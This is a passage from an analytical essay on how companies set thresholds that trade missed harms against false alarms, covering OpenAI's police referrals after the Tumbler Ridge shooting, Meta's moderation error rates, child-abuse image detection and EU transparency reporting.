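Accounts of what happened inside the company conflict. About a dozen employees discussed alerting the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. Lawsuits by people who were at the school allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and urged a referral, but that the public relations team overruled them. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called it "completely untrue" that public relations played a part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised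 to the town for not alerting the police.

British Columbia sued in September. Its lawsuit alleges that management rejected the review team's advice and that one telephone call to the police "could have prevented the tragedy" (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). No court has tested these allegations. In November, OpenAI asked a federal judge in California to dismiss all 41 lawsuits over the shooting. A later ruling requires the chat records to be released with most redactions removed (The News International, *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits*, 2026).

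According to OpenAI, the detector worked. The miss happened at the second check, where people applied a threshold written in words. A more sensitive detector would not have changed the result, though O'Leary also promised to reassess the software's thresholds regularly.

The outcome alone cannot show that the reviewers' threshold was too high. We would also need to know how many other accounts contained similar evidence and how many of their users went on to attack somebody. If there were ten such accounts, referring them all seems plainly right, but if there were 100,000, the police would have had to visit a huge number of harmless people. The released records may show how alarming this one account was, but they will not include those figures for other accounts.

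It is also uncertain what a referral would have achieved. The police had already visited Van Rootselaar several times over her mental health and had sometimes taken her into custody for assessment, according to Global News' *Calls for more information on mental health, gun history* (2026). They had once seized guns from the family home and later returned them, but a police commander said officers had never seized the two guns believed to have been used in the attack (Global News, 2026). Earlier contact had not prevented the attack, but officers who knew this history might have taken a new warning more seriously than OpenAI's staff, who could see only the conversations.

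### What changed afterwards

OpenAI had begun to loosen its criteria before the shooting. O'Leary explains that a user may be dangerous without mentioning a target, a method or a time, so reviewers no longer require all three. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the June 2025 account. OpenAI says in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Software flags an account, trained staff read the messages in context, and a small share of cases go on to a deeper investigation.

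OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no figure for earlier quarters and did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. This is about one referral for every 4.5 million weekly users, so OpenAI reports very few of its users to the police. The rate does not show how many referrals were correct or how many dangerous users OpenAI missed.

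Even when the false-alarm rate is very low, most alerts can be false. If 100 users were planning an attack, and OpenAI referred 90 of them along with one in a million of its other users (about 900 people), only about 9% of the 990 or so referrals would be correct. The true number of attackers is unknown, but with this many users the false-alarm rate has to be measured in fractions of a millionth.

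One referral that OpenAI cited as evidence of success shows what is at stake for the user. OpenAI passed information about a Brazilian farmer to the FBI, which forwarded it to the Brazilian authorities. They accused him of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. The referral may have saved the boy's life. But the man's lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that investigators received his messages without ChatGPT's replies. If the lawyer is right, an innocent man was detained because of a false alarm.

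### Harms of needless police visits

A needless visit from the police may lead to a psychiatric examination, and the examination to involuntary admission. Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025), in *A Danger to Self and Others*, studied such admissions in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. People were assigned to examining doctors largely by chance, and some doctors admitted people more readily than others, so the researchers could compare similar people who were and were not admitted.

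When the doctors would have disagreed about whether to admit someone, admission roughly doubled that person's risk of death by suicide or overdose over the next three months. It also nearly doubled the risk of being charged with a violent crime. The researchers found signs that admission disrupted people's housing and earnings, which may explain part of the effect. The finding does not apply to people whom every doctor would admit, and most police visits do not end in admission. But a low threshold for calling the police adds mainly doubtful cases, where admission seemed to do harm.

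These deaths can cancel the benefit of catching more cases. Suppose police respond to every alert from the detector that sends 62 needless alerts for every correct one, and their visits prevent one death per ten correct alerts. They then make about 620 needless visits for each death prevented. If one in 620 needless visits causes a death, the policy causes as many deaths as it prevents.

### Choosing a rule for each response

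| Response | When a miss wrongs someone | When a false alarm wrongs someone | Suitable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline number | If the service neglected a duty or promise | Hardly ever | Cap on misses |
| Alert to a chosen contact | If the service neglected its undertaking to the user | If it went beyond what the user agreed to | A threshold the user chooses |
| Alert to a parent | If the service neglected its undertaking to the family | If the alert exposes the teenager or reveals too much | A stated cost ratio |
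| Referral to the police | If the service knew of a serious threat and did too little | Usually | A range of exchange rates, with human review |

A cap on missed crises works for displaying helpline numbers because false alarms are nuisances, and the company can make them milder still. The cap should apply to each language and age group separately. Giving absolute priority to avoiding misses would require showing the number under every reply, and users would soon stop noticing it.

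Alerting a contact the user has chosen is the easiest case to justify, since the user bears most of the harm from both missed crises and false alarms. One person may want a friend to hear of any dark remark, and another only of an emergency. OpenAI could offer both settings and describe how often each is likely to raise a false alarm. Then nobody would have to decide for all users how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed crisis. It is best if users choose while they are well, as the people in Whiteside's focus groups wanted.

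Teenagers can't decide alone how to weigh missed crises against false alarms, and parents who decide for them don't bear the loss of privacy. A company should therefore state its cost ratio and ask both teenagers and parents for their views on it. A cap on misses would work badly for alerts to parents, because the company might have to send a great many to stay within it, and each one could damage a teenager's trust in their parents or in the chatbot.

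Police referrals are the hardest case because a missed alert and a false alarm can both be violations. The Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits now raise the legal question of whether OpenAI owed anyone a warning. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, compares the company to psychotherapists, who are required by a California case to protect people their patients threaten. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, according to McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*. Morally, the licence seems less important than what the company knew. Lazar points out that people breach no duty of rescue when they cannot know of the danger. This helps defend a service whose detector overlooked a veiled message, but it helps much less once trained staff have read the conversation.

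When the danger is to others, the two violations also fall on different people. A missed alert can leave victims unprotected from an attack, and a false alarm invades a harmless user's privacy. Neither the victims nor the user agreed to bear these risks. In a suicidal crisis, the same person may suffer either error, as in *Addington v. Texas*, but may be unable to say at the time which they would prefer.

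A range of exchange rates can still give reviewers some guidance. Suppose people who disagree about the exact rate can agree that a preventable attack is as bad as 100 to 2,000 needless police visits. If a referral stops one planned attack in four, a miss is as bad as 25 to 500 needless visits, because the other three attacks would have happened anyway. The cost-ratio rule then gives thresholds between about 3.8% and 0.2%. Reviewers should refer every case above 3.8% and none below 0.2%. For cases in between, they can look for more evidence, and if they find none, someone with a legitimate claim to decide has to choose.

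The company alone should not decide when to call the police. Canada's Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026, would require chatbot companies to have crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026). Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists liberty and protection from unreasonable searches among the rights that the bill may affect. Lawmakers could use the bill to set how strong the evidence must be before a company calls the police, and to require figures on both missed crises and false alarms. OpenAI has promised its first report on community safety for early 2027. For outsiders to judge the threshold, the report would need to show how many referrals the police found justified, and what later happened in a sample of the cases that reviewers did not refer.

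## Content moderation: wrongful removals and harmful posts left up

Social platforms decide whether to remove posts millions of times a day, and even in ordinary cases either error can seriously wrong someone, as it can when a chatbot company decides whether to call the police. Removal is the trigger here, so a false alarm silences an author whose post broke no rule, and a miss leaves up a threat or slur that its target goes on suffering.

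### Why neither error is just a nuisance

In autumn 2026, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, restricted the No Kings protest coalition, the campaign of Brazil's President Lula and a Florida Senate candidate. Meta blamed errors in its systems each time, according to *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026). Compensation would not settle a candidate's complaint, because voters would still have missed the message before the election.

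A platform that publishes rules invites people to build audiences and businesses under them. If it removes a post that followed the rules, it lets the author down and also falsely accuses them of breaking the rules. This is true even if the company has no duty to publish anybody, as it may argue, and even though the American constitutional right to free speech restrains governments rather than companies.

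Leaving a harmful post up can also wrong people. Meta left up a faked video about a British local politician's views on immigration. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions, overruled the company because the video contained hate speech against refugees (Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026)). The person who posts such a video does most of the wrong, but a platform that distributes it is more than a bystander, and the company can't plead ignorance once someone has reported the video.

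Some errors are minor, such as a holiday photo that disappears for an hour or a spam message that nobody reads. Others are serious, such as silencing a candidate or leaving up a death threat. No single exchange rate between wrongful removals and harmful posts left up could cover both the minor and the serious cases. Unlike the phone company, the platform also can't ask one person which risk they would rather run, because the two kinds of error fall on different people.

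### Douek on choosing errors

The legal scholar Douek (2021) argues in *Governing Online Speech* that platforms must choose which errors to make. In March 2020, Facebook banned advertisements for medical masks to stop people profiting from the pandemic. Its software then blocked volunteers sewing masks for hospitals, while some scammers' advertisements still ran. Loosening the filter would have blocked fewer volunteers but let through more scammers.

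Early debates about online speech treated each post as a right that other interests could rarely override, a view Douek calls "posts-as-trumps". She says the principles of proportionality and probability have replaced it. Under proportionality, a platform must justify any limit on speech by the interests it protects, and a greater limit needs a stronger justification. Probability means accepting that platforms handle too many posts to avoid all mistakes, and asking which error rates are reasonable and which errors to prefer. Proportionality therefore bears on how bad each error is, and probability on where to set the threshold. Douek wants platforms to explain their reasoning and be much more candid about error rates.

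One objection is that speech and safety have no common measure. Justice Antonin Scalia complained that weighing such interests is like asking whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. As with the phone bot, this objection is weak when comparing single errors but stronger when comparing large groups of mixed errors. Almost everyone would rather delay a harmless joke than leave up a credible death threat.

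Another worry is that thinking about error rates overlooks the individual. The candidate whose page vanished is no less wronged because 91% of removals were correct. On Dworkin's account of trials, though, the candidate could still demand any way of correcting the mistake that takes few resources, such as an appeal. Douek (2022), in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, adds that correcting errors one at a time is not enough, because the important decisions come before any individual case. *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, a published reply, disputes her picture of earlier scholarship as preoccupied with high-profile cases.

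The harder problem is who does the balancing. A court that applies proportionality gives public reasons and is bound by a constitution, whereas a platform earns money from the posts it leaves up and saves money by reviewing fewer. Douek accepts that most questions about speech rules have no right answer and concludes that the process for making the rules matters even more as a result, so a company that chooses a threshold privately and calls it proportionate meets only half of her demand.

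### Meta raises its thresholds

In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would require much higher confidence before its filters removed content. He called this a trade-off and said Meta would "catch less bad stuff". Meta would also limit the filters to illegal and very serious violations, and act on lesser ones only after a user reported them.

Meta's later reports cover both errors. For misses, they give prevalence, the estimated share of views that go to rule-breaking content. The table covers violent and graphic content on Facebook, where prevalence changed most.

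| Period | Wrongful removals | Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 10–20% of removals (December) | 0.06–0.07% |
| Early 2025 | US mistakes cut by half | About 0.09% |
| Spring 2025 | US mistakes cut by more than 75% | Rose because of the changes |
| Summer 2025 | Under 10% of removals on Facebook, under 13% on Instagram | 0.19–0.20% |
| Late 2025 | Steady, except when a bug briefly more than doubled them | 0.15–0.16% |
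| Spring 2026 | About 9% on Facebook, 8% on Instagram | 0.20–0.21% |

The first two rows come from Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), which attributed part of the early rise in graphic content to the work on reducing mistakes. *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributed a further rise to the same work. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first worldwide figures for mistakes and attributed higher prevalence largely to better-trained reviewers, who label the samples differently. *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) reported the fall in late 2025. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gave the latest figures and attributed the newest rise to world events.

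Prevalence stayed roughly level for most other kinds of content, but a small change in prevalence can reflect a large change in the share of harmful posts missed. Suppose a platform has a million posts that all get the same number of views, and 2,000 of them are harassment. Removing 1,500 of those leaves prevalence at 0.05%, while removing 1,000 leaves it at 0.10%. A rise of 0.05 percentage points would then mean the miss rate had doubled, from 25% to 50%.

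"Mistakes cut by half" is also ambiguous. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that the number of wrongful removals changes with the total number of removals, even when the share that are wrong stays the same. According to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*, Meta removed 7.4 million hateful posts in the first quarter of 2024 and 3.4 million a year later. A fall of that size would more than halve the mistakes even if each removal were as likely to be wrong as before.

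Meta also reported in early 2025 that users had appealed fewer removals and that it had restored less content. Fewer removals would produce both results, but so would users losing faith in appeals. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business on Facebook and Instagram with nearly a million followers until Meta flagged their accounts for deletion. She appealed, but a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not submit another. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition for human review of appeals, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*.

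Meta now relies more on users' reports, so it also misses harmful posts when reporting them is difficult. In November 2026, Meta avoided an EU fine by promising to make reporting easier. The EU's technology chief said people would no longer need up to 20 clicks to flag illegal content (CNA's *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting illicit posts easier* (2026)).

Meta says its newest AI systems reduce both kinds of error, making 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and finding 10% more violations. Some of its employees told the Guardian that the systems often remove harmless posts and struggle with nuance, especially outside English (Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Both accounts may be true, since average results can improve while results in some languages get worse.

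### What a before-and-after comparison cannot show

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, analysed nearly 8 million Facebook comments addressed to 100 members of Congress in the six months before and after Meta eased its content moderation. According to KSL's *Violent threats against lawmakers surged after Meta eased content moderation, report finds*, abusive comments rose from about 24,000 to 78,000 and violent threats roughly quadrupled. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment*, takes this as a sign that the looser approach caused the abuse.

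Meta's decision may well have contributed. Meta's figures don't rule that out, because comments to 100 politicians are a tiny part of Facebook and could change greatly without moving the average. But the comparison can't separate the effect of Meta's decision from the effects of everything else that changed that January, including the arrival of a new president. Comments to the same politicians on a platform that had kept its rules would have been a useful comparison.

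Even if Meta caused the whole increase, its threshold may not be the reason. The company also narrowed what its filters look for, ended fact-checking in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful conduct. A post that used to count as a miss might now count as permitted, which would lower measured prevalence without reducing the harm to the person targeted. Meta could isolate the threshold's effect by raising the threshold for a random half of posts and having the same reviewers judge both halves under the same rules.

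Such an experiment would also show how many hateful posts Meta leaves up for each wrongful removal it avoids. The percentages in the following example are invented, because Meta's headline figures cover all types of content together. Suppose that 85% of the 7.4 million removals of hateful posts were correct, and 91% of the later 3.4 million. Meta would then have made about 0.8 million fewer wrongful removals and about 3.2 million fewer correct ones. If nothing else had changed, it would have left up about four hateful posts for each wrongful removal it avoided, and so acted as though one wrongful removal were at least as bad as leaving up four such posts.

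### Child sexual abuse material

Removing images of child sexual abuse seems to call for absolute priority. Hardly anyone would leave them up for the sake of free speech, and each new viewer wrongs the child again. Besides deleting the images, platforms report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes reports on to the police. American law requires a company to report apparent abuse material once it becomes aware of it, but doesn't require the company to search for it.

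Companies that search for abuse images use two methods. Matching compares a digital fingerprint of each picture with fingerprints of known abuse images. Classifiers estimate whether a picture shows abuse, so they can find images that nobody has catalogued, but they produce more false alarms than matching does.

In August 2021, Apple announced a matching system for photos that iPhone users stored in its cloud. Encryption would prevent Apple from seeing any matched photo until an account had about 30 matches, and a person would then review them before Apple made a report. In a test on 100 million harmless images, Apple found three false matches. It assumed a higher rate of one in a million when choosing the threshold, and aimed to keep the chance of wrongly flagging an account below one in a trillion per year.

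At one false match per million photos, someone with 20,000 photos has about a 2% chance of at least one false match. The chance of reaching Apple's threshold of 30 matches is extremely small if the errors are independent. They might not be, because people take many similar pictures, and researchers soon made harmless images with matching fingerprints. With this threshold, someone who stored 29 known abuse images would never trigger a review. Apple therefore accepted that it would miss some of the most serious cases in order to protect innocent users from suspicion. Critics feared that governments would make Apple search for other material. Apple paused the plan within a month and abandoned it in December 2022.

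A single picture flagged by a classifier can lead to a closed account and a police investigation. Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times in 2022 that a San Francisco father had photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse wanted a doctor to see them. His phone copied the pictures to Google, whose software flagged them. Google closed his account and reported him. The police searched his data and found no crime, but Google still refused to restore the account. A father in Houston had a similar experience.

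A higher threshold might not have helped either father. The pictures did show a naked child, and were innocent because a doctor had requested them, but the detector had no information about that request. A reviewer who sees only the picture has the same problem. Asking the parent would clear up many such cases, but it would also give a real abuser a chance to destroy evidence, so the police may have to make discreet enquiries first.

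Meta's platforms sent more than 2.6 million reports of child exploitation in the last quarter of 2025, up from 1.7 million in the first. The company's published figures don't show how many were wrong, but police figures give some idea. According to the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, Irish police received 4,192 referrals from the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in 2020 and confirmed about a fifth as abuse material, while at least 11% were false positives. Germany's federal police received about 206,000 reports in 2024 and judged roughly half irrelevant under German criminal law. Some material is illegal in one country and legal in another, so a report judged irrelevant in Germany was not necessarily a detection error.

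False reports are hard to avoid because abuse images are rare. Suppose a company scans a billion photos, of which 1,000 show abuse. A classifier that catches 900 of them and wrongly flags one harmless photo in 10,000 raises about 100,000 false alarms, and fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct. If matching finds only the 500 images already in the database, it raises about 30 false alarms at the error rate from Apple's test, and 94% of its alarms are correct. The classifier finds 400 more images than matching does, but somebody has to look at about 100,000 of innocent people's photos, many of which are presumably intimate.

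Giving absolute priority to avoiding misses would mean sending all 100,000 to the police. A false report accuses a parent of one of the worst crimes, and an investigation can separate a child from an innocent family. The number of false reports would also delay the police in reaching children who are being abused. The duty to protect children therefore counts against some reports as well as in favour of others.

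The company can instead stop a picture from spreading on fairly weak evidence, since a wrongly blocked family photo is easy to restore. Closing an account or filing a report needs more evidence, and the report should include whatever the reviewer knows about the context. A reviewer must also consider who posted the image. According to Constantin, Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth organisation in New York, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers seized them. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* lists an exception to the right of appeal for "extreme safety concerns", so users facing the gravest accusations could be unable to appeal.

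### What regulators make platforms disclose

The EU's Digital Services Act goes furthest in requiring platforms to report errors in automated moderation. According to the European Commission, platforms must publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated systems. The largest must report every six months, and since July 2025 they have had to use a common template (European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024)). In Britain, the regulator Ofcom sends large platforms notices specifying what they must report. The United States has no such general federal requirement.

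The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) points out that the common format makes it easier to compare how much platforms remove in areas such as fraud or the protection of minors. It is harder to compare how often they are wrong. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the first reports from eight platforms and found problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness at all of them. Some platforms' reports also did not match the information they gave in the EU's public database of moderation decisions.

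Even reliable figures could mislead as long as each platform defines "accuracy" for itself. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, 100,000 of them wrongly, and reverses 5,000 of those wrongful removals on appeal. If it counts every other removal as correct, it can report 99.5% accuracy, although only 90% of its removals were right.

Appeals still give a minimum for the rate of wrongful removals. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, three Meta employees, show in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) how to use that minimum to check a target the platform has announced in advance. If a platform removes D posts and reverses R of those removals, and a share ε of the reversals did not correct real mistakes, at least (1 − ε)R/D of its removals were wrong. In their example, a platform aims for at most 3% wrongful removals but reverses 47,000 out of a million, or 4.7%. It has missed its target unless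 more than 36% of the reversals had some other reason, such as new evidence. Mistakes that nobody appeals can only raise the true figure, so the users who appeal need not be typical. But the Act doesn't require platforms to declare a target, so outsiders often have no target to check.

A single worldwide rate of correct removals can also hide errors in the cases people care about most. In early 2025, Meta acted on 366 million pieces of spam and 3.4 million hateful posts. If 92% of the spam removals were correct but only half of the hate speech removals were, the combined rate would still be 91.6%.

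The required figures are therefore not enough to judge a threshold. For each type of content and each major language, regulators would need the two shares that Wei and colleagues ask for: the share of removals that were correct and the share of violations that were caught. To work out the implied exchange rate, they would also need the share of posts at the threshold that break the rules.

### A rule for each type of content

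| Content | Suitable rule |
|---|---|
| Spam | A stated cost ratio |
| Nudity and graphic violence | A low threshold for a warning screen and a cost ratio for removal |
| Harassment and hate | A range of exchange rates, with review or milder responses in between |
| Election campaigns and protest groups | A cap on wrongful removals, with human review first |
| Credible threats | A low threshold for hiding the post, followed by quick review |
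| Child sexual abuse images | A cap on misses for blocking and a strict cap on false reports to the police |

Spam is the easiest case because most errors in either direction are nuisances, although a business that depends on its messages needs a quick way to appeal. Putting a warning screen over a picture makes a false alarm less harmful than removing the picture would, since people can still choose to view it.

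Reasonable people will disagree most about harassment. Suppose they can agree only that one wrongful removal is as bad as leaving up between half a harassing post and five of them. The cost-ratio rule gives thresholds between 33% and 83%. The platform should remove posts that are more than 83% likely to be harassment and leave up those below 33%. In between, it can recommend the post to fewer people, hide it from the person it addresses or send it to a reviewer. The range should come from a public process that includes both people who suffer abuse and people whose posts platforms often remove by mistake. Some people belong to both groups, since the digital-rights group EFF pointed in January 2025 to reports that automated mistakes had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content.

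For campaigns and protest groups, the cap should limit the share of legitimate posts that the platform removes. If it instead limited the share of removals that are wrong, the platform could meet it more easily by removing a larger number of obvious violations, which would not help a candidate whose page is wrongly removed a week before the vote.
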